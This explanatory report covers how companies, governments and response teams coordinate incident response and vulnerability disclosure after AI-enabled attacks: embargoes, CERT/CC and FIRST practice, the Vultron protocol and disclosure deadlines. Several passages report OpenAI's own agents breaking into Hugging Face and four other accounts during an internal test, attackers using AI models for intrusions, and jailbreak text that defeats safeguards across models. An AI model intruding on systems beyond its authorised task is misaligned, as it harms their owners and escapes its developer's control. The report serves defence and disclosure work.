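# Agreements between companies, governments and security bodies for joint response and vulnerability disclosure after AI-enabled attacks

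## What is a coordination agreement, and what must it do after an AI-enabled attack?

A coordination agreement in computer security is a standing arrangement between organisations that sets out how they will act together when someone finds or attacks a weakness in software that many of them make or use. The parties are usually software companies, volunteer projects, organisations that run the software and government security agencies. They now also include AI developers, the companies that train AI models, most of which also run them for customers, because AI systems can find such weaknesses and carry out much of an intrusion. An AI-enabled attack is an intrusion in which an AI system did a substantial part of the work. People may have directed the system, or a developer's own agents (AI systems that pursue long tasks by themselves) may have acted without instruction.

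### Flaws, fixes and the people who handle them

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software that lets someone do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Some exploits serve only to demonstrate that a flaw exists, according to the disclosure guide from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, but it protects nobody until someone installs it. CERT/CC therefore distinguishes between a product and its instances, or installed copies. Microsoft can fix Windows 10 once, but every organisation with a server running Windows 10 then has to patch that server. Most of the difficulties described below arise because the people who can write the fix rarely know everyone who needs it.

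A CVE identifier is the public catalogue number of a known flaw. It lets a software company, a hospital and a government agency confirm that they mean the same flaw, though a newly discovered one may not have a number yet. "Zero-day" is a looser term. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international association of response teams, uses it both when a flaw's details are published before a fix exists and when a flaw becomes known because attackers are already using it. The difference matters in an emergency because anyone may know about a flaw once it is published, while perhaps only one intruder knows about a flaw used in an attack.

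Most people who find flaws practise coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainer (the person or group that looks after it, or the vendor if a company sells it) and allows time for a fix before one or both of them publish. FIRST cites an internet survey of about 400 researchers in which 92 per cent followed some form of this practice and 4 per cent published everything immediately. CERT/CC stopped using an older name, "responsible disclosure", because vendors called it irresponsible to publish without a patch, while finders called it irresponsible to take so long to produce one.

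An embargo is the period during which the parties agree not to disclose a vulnerability publicly. Unless a binding agreement provides otherwise, it is a courtesy that the finder or coordinator extends to the vendor, according to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

A coordinator is a body that brings together the parties affected by one flaw. The oldest is CERT/CC. According to TechTarget's *CERT Computer Emergency Readiness Team*, a worm (a self-spreading program) disabled about a tenth of the internet in November 1988, and the US defence research agency DARPA responded by having Carnegie Mellon set up the centre so that experts could reach one another in emergencies. Companies and states have since built their own teams. A company may have one team to defend its networks and another to handle flaws in the products it sells. National teams, such as the Cybersecurity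 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States or JPCERT/CC in Japan, take reports from across their country and often act as coordinators.

### What a document without legal force can do

Organisations can write down what they expect of one another in several ways. A contract is an exchange of promises that a court will enforce. A confidentiality agreement is a contract to keep information secret, and anyone who breaks it may have to pay damages. A law also binds people who never signed anything. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, for instance, obliges software suppliers that operate in the Union to maintain a policy for receiving reports of flaws. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what the parties intend to do, usually without legal force, though a court may still treat it as a contract if its wording amounts to firm promises.

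Practitioners doubt that a coordination agreement should be a contract, at least where secrecy is concerned. CERT/CC accepts that vendors in a supply chain may want binding disclosure agreements, but adds that it is often not feasible to get every party to sign one, and gives this as a reason to keep embargoes short. A volunteer maintainer may have no lawyer to read the contract, and someone who finds the same flaw independently is not bound by it. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and the Japanese, Dutch and British national teams, goes further and advises suppliers against blanket confidentiality agreements, on the grounds that openness builds trust with customers and researchers.

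A memorandum can still accomplish a lot, nearly all of it before an emergency. It can list contacts and their telephone numbers, which doesn't require legal enforceability. CERT/CC observes that channels vendors improvise in the middle of a case cause delays and errors. A memorandum can also establish who decides. FIRST recommends that when several coordinators take up the same case, they choose one as lead, and the parties can make that choice in advance.

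The US government has taken this kind of preparation furthest among its own agencies. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) require every civilian federal agency to keep a standing authorization on file with CISA, so that CISA's staff can enter the agency's networks to help without first negotiating permission. An agency must notify CISA within one hour of determining that an incident has occurred, and CISA then has another hour to return a tracking number and a risk rating. Private parties could write the same deadlines into a memorandum, but a software company that missed one would only be breaking a promise, whereas agencies must follow federal reporting rules and CISA's binding directives.

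A document without legal force can still change the parties' legal position. The U.S. Department of Justice's framework for vulnerability disclosure programmes, for example, expressly creates no enforceable rights. But an organisation that follows it will state clearly which kinds of testing it authorises. Whether testing breaks the federal computer-crime statute depends on authorisation, which such a statement can provide. The department expects researchers who stay within what the organisation has authorised to be much less likely to break the statute.

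A coordination agreement cannot be used to punish its participants. CERT/CC advises against punitive measures even towards people who seem to have leaked a secret, and notes that everyone remains free to choose whom to work with next time. Being excluded would harm a company that depends on early notice of vulnerabilities, but would hardly affect an organisation that expects to need the others only once.

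### Three kinds of case, and who knows what

Older disclosure practice has no defined role for the AI developer. The diagram in CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* connects the finder, reporter, vendor, coordinator, deployer (the organisation that runs the software) and, finally, the public. Whether an AI developer should be included, and in what role, depends on how AI was involved. Attackers may have used a model, AI may have found a flaw that others could soon find and exploit, or a developer's own agents may have broken into someone else's systems.

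An invented example shows the difference. Three volunteers maintain Ferry, a free program for sending large files. A hospital and about 4,000 other organisations use it. Many don't know they use it, because it is built into a medical archive they bought from a software company. A flaw in Ferry's login page lets strangers in without a password.

| Party | Attackers use an AI model | AI finds the flaw before any attack | A developer's own agents break in |
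|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Times, addresses and commands in its logs; not the model, and perhaps not the flaw | Nothing | The same kind of logs, with no sign of who is behind them |
| AI developer | The account, the requests and the model's answers, if it hosts the model; nothing if the attackers run the model themselves | The flaw and a working exploit, if its own staff were looking; otherwise perhaps a customer's transcript that nobody has read | What the agents did, which flaws they used and what else they touched, once someone looks |
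| Ferry's maintainers | How the code works and how long a fix will take; nothing of the attack | The finder's report | Nothing until the developer or the hospital calls |
| Archive company | Which customers have Ferry without knowing it | The same, if anyone tells it about the flaw | The same, if anyone tells it about the flaw |
| National response team | Reports from other victims, if they have filed any | Which essential services would suffer most | The hospital's report, if the hospital has filed one |

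"The national team" can mean several agencies. In the United States, according to CISA's playbooks, the Justice Department investigates the attackers through the FBI, CISA helps victims protect their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gathers what the intelligence services know. A company with only one contact listed for "government" would therefore reach only one of the three.

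When outsiders have misused a model, the hospital and the AI developer each have only part of the evidence. The hospital can see that somebody got in at two in the morning. The developer may be able to see a customer asking for a way through Ferry's login page, and perhaps the names of the next forty targets, but not whether any attempt succeeded. If the attackers used an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public so that anyone can run it privately, only the attackers can see how it was used. The victim often cannot tell whether the model was hosted or open-weight. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported an intrusion by AI agents in July 2026, it had a log of more than 17,000 events and still did not know which kind of model was behind them, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A victim in that position has to ask several AI developers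 at once whether their models were used, and each developer that quickly rules out its own models narrows the search.

When AI has found a flaw that nobody has yet exploited, there is no victim and no log of an attack. Defenders hoped this was the case with the critical flaws of October 2026 in the web programming language PHP. Nobody can know for certain whether somebody else has found the same flaw, but the finder knows how much effort the search took, which is a useful clue. If a widely available model found the Ferry flaw in an afternoon, the volunteers need to know that along with the technical report, because it affects how long they can safely take.

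When a developer's own agents have broken in, the developer is the source of the attack, the best witness to it and the finder of the flaws. The victim, meanwhile, will be looking for a criminal. Five days after Hugging Face publicly reported an attack, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried it out during an internal test. OpenAI later added that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services. The agents had only read data from two of these accounts and had not used those two against Hugging Face, so Hugging Face's logs would have been little help in finding them. The account owners depended on OpenAI to investigate and notify them, and a company with its reputation at stake has reasons to do both slowly.

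### Stopping the attack and disclosing the flaw

The hospital must get the intruder out of its network (incident response), and at the same time Ferry's maintainers must repair the program for everybody and disclose the flaw publicly (vulnerability response). CISA's playbooks contain a separate procedure for each job. If a team removing an intruder learns that a particular flaw let the intruder in, it opens the vulnerability procedure. An agency that checks its systems for a flaw immediately opens the incident procedure if it finds signs that the flaw has been exploited. The check sorts systems into those without the flaw, those that have it but show no trace of an attack, and those that an attacker has entered. Most of Ferry's 4,000 users would fall into the second group and need a patch or a way to switch the login page off, while the hospital is in the third group and needs investigators.

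The two jobs conflict because the first requires secrecy and the second requires publicity. CISA warns agencies against "tipping off" an attacker. It advises them to telephone the users of compromised machines instead of emailing them, and not to upload the attacker's software to public analysis services, where the attacker might notice it. Intruders often keep several ways back in, and one who learns of the investigation too early can switch to another before the defenders have found them all. CISA concedes that waiting is also risky, since the intruder stays inside in the meantime.

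The advice on disclosure is the opposite. Once there is evidence that attackers are using a flaw, CERT/CC regards the embargo as "effectively moot" and wants everyone ready to end it immediately and publish whatever advice exists. FIRST likewise recommends an embargo only when there is no clear evidence that the flaw is already public or in use. This is sound, because keeping a flaw secret when attackers already know about it mainly keeps defenders ignorant. But if the hospital follows the response advice and the volunteers follow the disclosure advice, Ferry's security notice will alert the intruder that defenders are searching. With thousands of other organisations exposed, publication should take priority. A delay of some hours, so that the hospital can cut off access first, may still be worthwhile if nobody else is under attack. If the parties have not agreed beforehand who decides, they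 will be arguing about it while the intruder still has access.

The content of a warning raises the same problem as its timing. Almost anything that helps a victim is of some use to an attacker:

- Indicators of compromise, traces such as an address or a pattern in a log, tell other organisations what to search for. They also tell the attacker what to change, and CISA notes that lists of addresses go stale quickly for this reason.
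- A patch shows anyone who compares the old code with the new where the flaw was. FIRST warns that one vendor's fix can expose the same flaw in another vendor's product.
- A demonstration exploit lets users test their own systems and gives attackers a head start. Attackers can typically build an attack faster than vendors can produce a fix and users can install it, in FIRST's experience.

FIRST describes a compromise, a notice that names the product, the worst that could happen and where details will appear, but not the type of flaw or any of the changed code. On 28 April 2016 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced that fixes for several serious flaws would come out on 3 May, which gave users five days to find their copies and get staff ready. AI probably makes such notices less safe than they were in 2016. A product name alone, which is little help to an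 attacker who must read the code by hand, is more useful to one who can have a capable model search it overnight.

Whether to keep a flaw secret or warn others early depends on who already knows about it. If criminals used a hosted model to attack the hospital, secrecy protects the other 4,000 organisations only from other criminals, so the case for an early warning is strong. The AI developer then faces a dilemma similar to the hospital's. Closing the attackers' account takes away their tool but also alerts them, while leaving it open to watch them lets the attack continue. If AI found the flaw and there has been no attack, secrecy is most useful, because a detailed public warning could prompt one. Secrecy does not stay useful for long, however, since malicious actors may discover the same flaw independently, as CISA and its partner agencies note.

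Under CERT/CC's wording, an embargo ends once someone has exploited the flaw, a rule that fits badly when the intruder is a developer's own AI agents. The only known exploiter is then a system that its owner can switch off, and publishing before a fix exists would reveal the flaw to people who do not know about it. On 21 July, OpenAI said that it had reported the flaw to the vendor, but described the product through which its models had reached the internet only by its function. It named the product, Artifactory, on 28 July. In such cases it makes more sense to ask whether anyone hostile is likely to know about the flaw now than whether anyone has ever used it. The developer should not be the only one to answer, because it can vouch for its own agents but not for others who may have found the same flaw.

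## How do many parties disclose one flaw together?

Coordinated disclosure began as an arrangement between one finder and one vendor, but by the time FIRST revised its guidelines in 2020, that no longer matched how people build software. Security Magazine's *FIRST updates coordination principles for multi-party vulnerability coordination and disclosure* lists open-source development, bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and supply chains among the complications. Householder (2022), in *Designing Vultron*, treats the two-party case as the smallest version of the general one. In this model, everyone who learns of a flaw keeps asking what to do about it and who else needs to know, and the case ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

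### From the report to the release

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers a vendor's dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports, publishing advisories and coordinating with other vendors. A second standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the vendor's internal work, from receiving a report to releasing a fix and following it up.

**Intake.** A report first has to reach somebody who will read it. CISA and its partner agencies want suppliers to list their contact details in security.txt, a short file that websites use for this purpose, and to reply within a set time, such as two to three business days. They advise against sending reports through ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or accidentally disclose them. They accept that expectations differ for open-source maintainers. The three volunteers behind Ferry, the invented file-transfer program from the previous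 section, could ask a coordinator to take reports for them.

**Validation.** The recipient then checks whether the report is true. ISO/IEC 30111 lets the recipient stop early if the report duplicates an earlier one, the product is obsolete, the problem is unrelated to security, or the flaw is in another vendor's product. FIRST has a separate use case, numbered 0, for reports that turn out to describe no vulnerability. Householder advises recipients to keep an unconvincing report open for a while so that the reporter can add evidence, but accepts that a vendor may reject any report without a working exploit. More vendors will probably want to require one, because AI can now produce plausible findings faster than maintainers can check them. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) starts from this problem.

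Affected vendors can learn of a shared flaw in several ways. Sometimes the finder writes to them directly. Sometimes the first vendor tells the others or asks a coordinator to do it. In supply chains, each supplier often tells the companies that build on its code. CERT/CC has seen all of these patterns, according to Householder. Supplier-by-supplier notification could fail in Ferry's case, because the volunteers may not know that a medical archive contains their program. FIRST recommends bringing in a coordinator when appropriate, and it clearly is here.

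The parties should agree on an end date for the embargo as early as possible, because agreement is easier while the group is small.

CISA and its partners suggest that suppliers show the fix to the finder, who can check that it works, and look for other flaws of the same class in the product. They want suppliers to release the fix within the promised time, even if no regular update is due. They also oppose silent fixes, which repair a flaw without mentioning it, because users are less likely to install an update when they don't know what it is for.

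Only a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation authorised by the CVE Program, can assign a CVE identifier to a flaw. The agencies consider suppliers best placed to assign identifiers to flaws in their own products and encourage them to become numbering authorities. Ferry's volunteers and the archive company should use the same identifier for the same faulty code.

CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets the goal that the agency, the vendors and the reporter all disclose simultaneously. An embargo sets only the earliest time anyone may publish, so parties that want to publish together must also agree on a release time.

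### Marking information for people and for machines

While a case is secret, participants need to know whom they may tell. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender puts on a document:

- TLP:RED limits it to the individual recipients.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT lets recipients share it within their own organisation, with those who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER also lets them share it with clients who need it to protect themselves.
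- TLP:GREEN allows circulation within the security community, but not publication.
- TLP:CLEAR allows anyone to pass it on.

If the coordinator sends the archive company a warning marked AMBER, the company can alert the hospital, but it can't if the coordinator marks it AMBER+STRICT. If the warning is marked only "confidential", the company would have to guess whether it could share it. The labels have no legal force of their own and contain no date, so they supplement an embargo but can't replace one.

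Once the case is public, the hard part is getting the notice to the right people. CISA and its partners recommend the Common Security Advisory Framework, a standard, machine-readable format for advisories. An advisory in this format can list the affected products and versions, the CVE identifier and the available remedies. A hospital can automatically compare it with a list of the products it runs, but this works only if the product names match. The hospital's list includes the archive but not Ferry, so Ferry's advisory would produce no alert, and the archive company has to publish its own.

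### Vultron: three state machines for one case

CERT/CC has tried to turn multi-party disclosure into a protocol precise enough for software to help carry out. Vultron describes a case with three state machines, each a set of conditions and the permitted moves between them. Householder keeps them separate because they can change independently. For example, a vendor may set a report aside while the embargo continues, and attackers can act regardless of either.

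| Machine | States | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|
| Report (one for each participant) | Start, Received, Invalid, Valid, Accepted, Deferred, Closed | Start to Received; Received to Valid or Invalid; Invalid to Valid or Closed; Valid to Accepted or Deferred; Accepted to Deferred or Closed; Deferred to Accepted or Closed |
| Embargo (one for the whole case) | None, Proposed, Active, Revise, Exited | None to Proposed; Proposed to Active or back to None; Active to Revise or Exited; Revise to Active or Exited |
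| Case | 32 combinations of six yes-or-no facts | One fact at a time changes from no to yes, and never back |

In the report machine, "Accepted" means that the participant is working on the report, and "Deferred" means that the report is valid but has to wait. A valid report cannot go straight to "Closed" because closure, unlike deferral, is irreversible. In the embargo machine, "Revise" means that somebody has proposed a new date while the old one remains in force.

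Six yes-or-no facts describe a disclosure case: whether the vendor knows of the flaw, whether a fix is ready, whether users have installed it, whether the public knows of the flaw, whether an exploit is public, and whether anyone has observed attacks. These would allow 64 combinations, but a vendor can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about and users can't install a fix that doesn't exist, which leaves 32. Only the first three facts vary from one participant to another.

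The main rule for participants is to tell the others whenever one of their states changes. This matters because the number of possible combinations of states grows rapidly with the number of participants. Householder calculates that a case with one reporter, one coordinator and two vendors has at least 215,040 combinations. A case with 200 vendors, which CERT/CC considers large but not atypical, has about 10²⁴⁴.

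In embargo negotiations, the rule is that the shortest proposal wins. Suppose a finder offers 30 days and the vendor wants 45. Both are willing to keep the flaw secret for the first 30 days, so they already agree on that period. The vendor should accept the 30 days and immediately ask for more. If it refuses, there is no embargo, and the finder may publish at once.

An embargo must end when the flaw or an exploit for it becomes public. It should end when there is evidence of attacks, but Householder doesn't make this a "must", because a small group may be using a flaw that other attackers don't know about, and publication might help those attackers more than it helps defenders. An embargo may also end once enough vendors have fixes, even if some are still working on theirs.

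Participants must not propose or accept a new embargo when there is evidence that adversaries are exploiting the flaw. If a developer's own agents count as adversaries, this rule would have denied the vendor of Artifactory an embargo after OpenAI's agents had used the flaw in it. Parties to an agreement can avoid this by defining "adversaries" to exclude agents that their developer has stopped. Without an embargo, participants can still choose not to publish, but they have made no promise to withhold the information.

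### A two-vendor case with a late arrival

Suppose that in Ferry's case a finder reports the flaw before any attack and a coordinator helps. Vultron counts both the volunteers and the archive company as vendors.

| Day | What happens | Ferry's report | Archive company's report | Embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The finder sends the report and proposes 30 days; Ferry's published policy says 45 | Received | Start | Revise; day 30 in force |
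| 2 | Ferry confirms the flaw and starts work; the finder declines 45 days | Accepted | Start | Active until day 30 |
| 9 | The coordinator invites the archive company, which accepts the embargo, receives the report and asks for day 60 | Accepted | Received | Revise; day 30 in force |
| 11 | The company confirms the flaw and starts work; the others decline day 60 but agree to day 37 | Accepted | Accepted | Active until day 37 |
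| 20 | Ferry has a fix | Accepted | Accepted | Active until day 37 |
| 33 | The hospital reports a break-in through Ferry; the coordinator ends the embargo and Ferry publishes | Accepted | Accepted | Exited |
| 35 | The archive company releases its fix and the hospital installs it | Accepted | Accepted | Exited |

On day 9, the coordinator offers the new company the existing embargo and sends the report only after the company accepts. Otherwise, the company would know about the flaw without having promised to keep it secret. Once it has accepted, the company has the same right as everyone else to ask for a later date, and the existing date stays in force while the others consider the request.

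If an archive company had a policy of publishing after seven days, the others could shorten the embargo, ask the company to make an exception, leave it out, or wait to tell it until a week before the embargo ends. Householder allows all four. Waiting keeps the flaw secret but leaves the company only a week to protect its customers, so vendors with short deadlines have good reason to make exceptions in multi-party cases.

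If a second finder had meanwhile reported the same flaw to the archive company under a separate embargo, the two cases would merge, and the earlier date would apply until everyone agreed on another. In 2022, Householder called such mergers relatively rare. They are likely to become more common as more people search the same code with similar AI models.

When the attack comes on day 33, Ferry can publish a fix within hours because it finished one on day 20. Both vendors followed the protocol, but the archive company learned of the flaw nine days after Ferry and has no fix ready. It can only tell its customers to switch off the login page, and the hospital waits two more days.

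### Telling skill from luck

We would need many cases to tell whether Ferry coordinated well or was just lucky that the attackers took 33 days. Vultron builds on *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, an earlier paper where Householder and Jonathan Spring judge disclosure by the order in which the six facts become true.

Six events could happen in 720 orders, but three rules reduce these to 70. First, the vendor must know of the flaw before it has a fix, and the fix must exist before anyone installs it. Second, publishing an exploit immediately makes the flaw public. Third, the vendor immediately learns whatever the public knows. Householder and Spring then calculate how often a desirable order would occur by chance, assuming a process without skill in which each event still possible is equally likely to come next.

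| Desirable order | Expected by chance |
|---|---|
| Fix installed before the public knows | 3.7% |
| Fix ready before the public knows | 11.1% |
| Fix installed before an exploit is public | 16.7% |
| Fix installed before attacks | 18.8% |
| Fix ready before an exploit is public | 33.3% |
| Vendor knows before the public | 33.3% |
| Fix ready before attacks | 37.5% |
| Public knows before an exploit is public | 50.0% |
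| Exploit public before attacks | 50.0% |
| Public knows before attacks | 66.7% |
| Vendor knows before an exploit is public | 66.7% |
| Vendor knows before attacks | 75.0% |

The top rows are the hardest to achieve by accident and the best evidence of skill. A public exploit before attacks is preferred only because defenders are worse off when attackers have the exploit to themselves. This doesn't mean that anyone should publish exploits.

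The score for each order is the observed share minus the chance share, divided by one minus the chance share:

skill = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score of 0 is no better than luck, 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than luck. Suppose a vendor has a fix ready before the public knows in 80 of 100 cases. Its score is (0.80 − 0.111) / 0.889, or 0.775. If it also learns of the flaw before any attack in 80 of 100 cases, its score for that is (0.80 − 0.75) / 0.25, or 0.20. The first result is far more impressive because luck alone would produce it in 11.1% of cases, compared with 75% for the second.

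The score's weak point is its assumption that all possible events are equally likely. Most flaws never have public exploits or observed attacks, as Householder acknowledges, so a vendor whose products attract no attention will score well without doing much. If AI helps attackers find flaws faster, a vendor's score will fall even though its work is as good as before. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing similar vendors over the same period than for following one vendor over many years.

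### Tying an approval to what people approved

A protocol like Vultron tracks who knows what, but somebody still has to approve each message. Before an approved message is sent, the evidence may change, or someone may add a recipient or edit the text. This risk grows when AI agents draft the reports and suggest whom to tell. Syed and Khan propose a system called FedTrust-CVDv2 to address it.

In this design, each human approval expires and covers only one version of the evidence, one action, one set of recipients and one exact text. The system identifies the evidence and the text by digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the original. Before anything goes out, an automatic gate checks that the approval still matches, that nobody has revoked it and that the people who gave it had the authority to do so. Any material change creates a new version of the case and cancels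 the approvals that depended on the old one. AI may summarise evidence and draft fixes, but it cannot sign as a human.

The gate also checks the evidence. Separate organisations repeat the test, and a finding is fully verified only if signs of the flaw appear in the vulnerable program but not in a harmless comparison or in the repaired version, if there is one. Two AI agents run by the same company don't count as separate organisations. The requirements depend on the action. A private report to the vendor needs only credible evidence and one responsible reviewer, so it doesn't have to wait for a fix or a second test. A public advisory can require stronger evidence and several signatures, while an urgent defensive notice needs an on-call human and a shortened text.

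Syed and Khan tested the gate on 675 constructed cases, 25 variants of each of 27 situations. One situation was valid, and the other 26 each contained a single fault, such as an expired approval or a substituted recipient. The gate accepted all 25 valid cases and rejected all 650 invalid ones. They then removed one safeguard at a time. The gate let through 75 invalid cases without the comparison tests, 50 without the check for independent organisations, and 50 without the check for revoked approvals. It let through 25 when they removed the match on evidence, and the same number when they removed the match on recipients or the match on text.

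These results show little more than that the program enforces the rules its designers wrote. The totals depend on how many situations the designers wrote for each fault, so the total of 75 doesn't mean that the comparison tests are three times as important as the match on recipients. No real vendor, coordinator or CVE service took part. Syed and Khan apply the design to the PHP flaws of October 2026 only in retrospect, and they don't claim that it would have prevented any attacks.

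They also haven't measured how much time the extra checks take. It could be a lot in a large case, because adding a recipient cancels approvals. When the archive company joined on day 9, somebody would have had to approve the affected messages again, and a case with 200 vendors could require this many times unless the coordinator invited them in batches. But a coordinator can apply the central idea without the whole system, by showing the approver the recipients and the final text, and asking again if either changes.

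### When the flaw is in an AI model

Some flaws in AI models also affect several developers at once. Text that makes one company's model ignore its safeguards may work on its competitors' models too. An attacker who found such text could get help with break-ins from whichever model was available.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and others, 2025) called for standard reports of AI flaws, legal protection for people who look for them and better ways of passing reports to everyone affected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Recipients don't pass reports on by default, so a researcher who finds a flaw shared by four developers has to work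 out where each one takes reports and file four times.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form meant to replace this with a single submission. It asks a few questions to classify the problem, then only the follow-up questions that apply, and produces a machine-readable report. Reporters can send it to several developers, coordinators and databases, or download it and distribute it themselves. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Among these experts, reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. Developers need to know the model's version and whether the reporter used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most existing forms have a standard field only for the model's name.

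A form can deliver the report, but the developers still have to agree when to publish. Vultron applies fairly well to that decision. Each developer is a vendor with its own report and its own progress towards a fix, and they all share one embargo. The embargo matters even more than it does for ordinary software, because if one developer publishes the text that defeats its safeguards, anyone can try it on the other models within minutes.

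A software maintainer can often show that a patch fixes a particular flaw, but retraining a model or adding a filter may only make the unwanted behaviour rarer. The finder therefore has to test the fix many times, with variations of the original text, before anyone can call it ready.

Deploying a fix can be easier if the developer hosts the model. The developer can change the model for all its customers without asking them to install anything, so the fix can be in place before the public knows of the flaw, which is the hardest order to achieve in Householder and Spring's table. The developer of an open-weight model can only release a corrected version. People who downloaded the old one can keep using it, and attackers who want to exploit the flaw have reason to do so. An embargo on such a flaw still gives the companies that run the model time to add their own protections.

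## How long should a flaw stay secret when AI can find it again?

Every embargo needs an end date, whether the flaw is in a file-transfer program or an AI model. A later date gives maintainers more time to write a fix, but it also gives other people more time to find the flaw, which AI has made much easier. Organisations that disclose flaws disagree widely about how long an embargo should last.

### Current limits

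CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls for publication 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that searches widely used products for unknown flaws, gives vendors 90 days. Makers of Linux systems prepare updates together on a private mailing list called linux-distros, where Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* caps embargoes at 14 days. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed limit. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets the newest limits, which replace a 90-day window for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027.

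| Organisation | Usual limit | If attackers are using the flaw | Reasons for a longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably sooner | Changes to a standard or to core parts of an operating system |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days | Up to 14 more days if the vendor commits to a fix by then |
| Openwall (linux-distros) | 14 days, preferably under 7 | No separate limit | None |
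| OpenAI | None; usually waits for the maintainer's consent | May publish without consent | Not needed |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, 45 for others | 7 days | Software that is hard to update; changes to a specification |

These limits are not directly comparable because they start at different points. CERT/CC, Google and Anthropic count from the report, before anyone has begun to write a fix. Openwall asks finders to approach the software's developers first, and for flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), finders must wait for a fix before they write to the list. Its 14 days are mainly for adapting and testing finished fixes. In 2012, a distributor objected that a week left little time for testing. The list's administrator, Solar Designer (2012), replied in *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* that short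 embargoes let distributors who finish early protect their users sooner, and reduce the risk of leaks and rediscovery, which was already a concern when people did all the searching.

Anthropic's change also shortens two other waiting periods. If a maintainer doesn't answer, the company will aim to call in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a fix is available, it will publish full technical details after 30 days instead of 45. It will negotiate a timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws that only a new internet specification can fix. The new limits don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, and Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic gave no deadline for those. This gap is awkward because if one model can find a flaw unaided, another may well find it too.

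A limit also matters only if the finder enforces it. In November 2026, Anthropic had still not disclosed some serious flaws that were past its old 90-day deadline, and it gave their maintainers 30 more days. Google has been stricter, granting extensions in 10 of 2,103 cases. One, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, ran to 216 days. Four others extended the seven-day limit for flaws already under attack, so even a strict finder sometimes considers a week too short.

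### What a deadline does to a vendor

A vendor that postpones a fix saves money, while its customers bear most of the losses if attackers find the flaw first. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled this conflict in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In the model, a vendor left to itself typically releases a fix later than is best for society, and a body such as CERT/CC can speed up the release by shortening the period of secrecy. More time doesn't always produce a better fix. Open Source Security's *Vulnerability economics* (2026) observes that the incentive to delay is strongest for minor flaws, which companies find easiest to postpone. Anthropic's longer limit for less serious flaws therefore gives vendors more time where they have the least reason to hurry, though it also lets them fix the dangerous flaws first.

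Google's experience supports disclosure deadlines. For more than a decade, its researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date, and many fixes took over six months. After the team introduced deadlines, one vendor responded 40 per cent faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Since February 2015, vendors have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day extension. Google published the other 60 without a fix. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from a general change in the industry.

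It is much less certain whether vendors could meet a 30-day deadline. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the team's reports for 2026 with the dates of any fixes. Of the 84 reports that were at least 30 days old by 3 November, vendors had fixed 18 (21 per cent) within 30 days. Of the 78 that were at least 45 days old, vendors had fixed 27 (35 per cent) within 45 days. Google had given them 90 days, so they had no reason to work to Anthropic's limits. The reports also come from one team and include many flaws in Apple and Samsung image software.

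Fix times varied widely between vendors. The developers of FreeType, a library that draws text on screens, fixed each of four flaws within four days. Imagination, which designs graphics processors, took between 84 and 101 days. A processor company's customers then have to build the fix into their own products, which adds a delay that Willis (2025) of Project Zero calls the upstream gap.

Deadlines also work less well on volunteers. A company facing publication can reassign engineers, but Ferry's three volunteers have nobody to reassign, so they may release a worse fix or none. The PHP Foundation tells maintainers in *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) that they decide the timeline and can work at a sustainable pace. A finder who publishes after 30 days regardless takes that decision away from them.

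### How often others find the same flaw

Anthropic justifies its shorter limits by saying it sees more rediscovery as models improve, but it gives no rate. The best public evidence comes from maintainers. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an exchange on the public oss-security mailing list, Lang (2026) reported that Red Hat was receiving duplicate reports from separate groups using language models while the first report was still under embargo. Bagnall (2026) estimated there that Samba, a file-sharing program, had received more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws. Two teams also independently found one of the critical PHP flaws of October 2026.

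The company ROI AI (2026), however, wrote that it had reported about a dozen flaws to the cloud software project OpenStack and that nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that many projects no longer answer AI-generated reports that they reject, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence. A dozen reports to one project are also too few to show how common duplicates are.

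Older measurements of how often different people find the same flaw are now mainly of historical interest. In 2017, researchers at RAND and a separate team of Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris each tried to estimate this rate, but their data came from a period when finding a serious flaw usually required a skilled person with time to spare.

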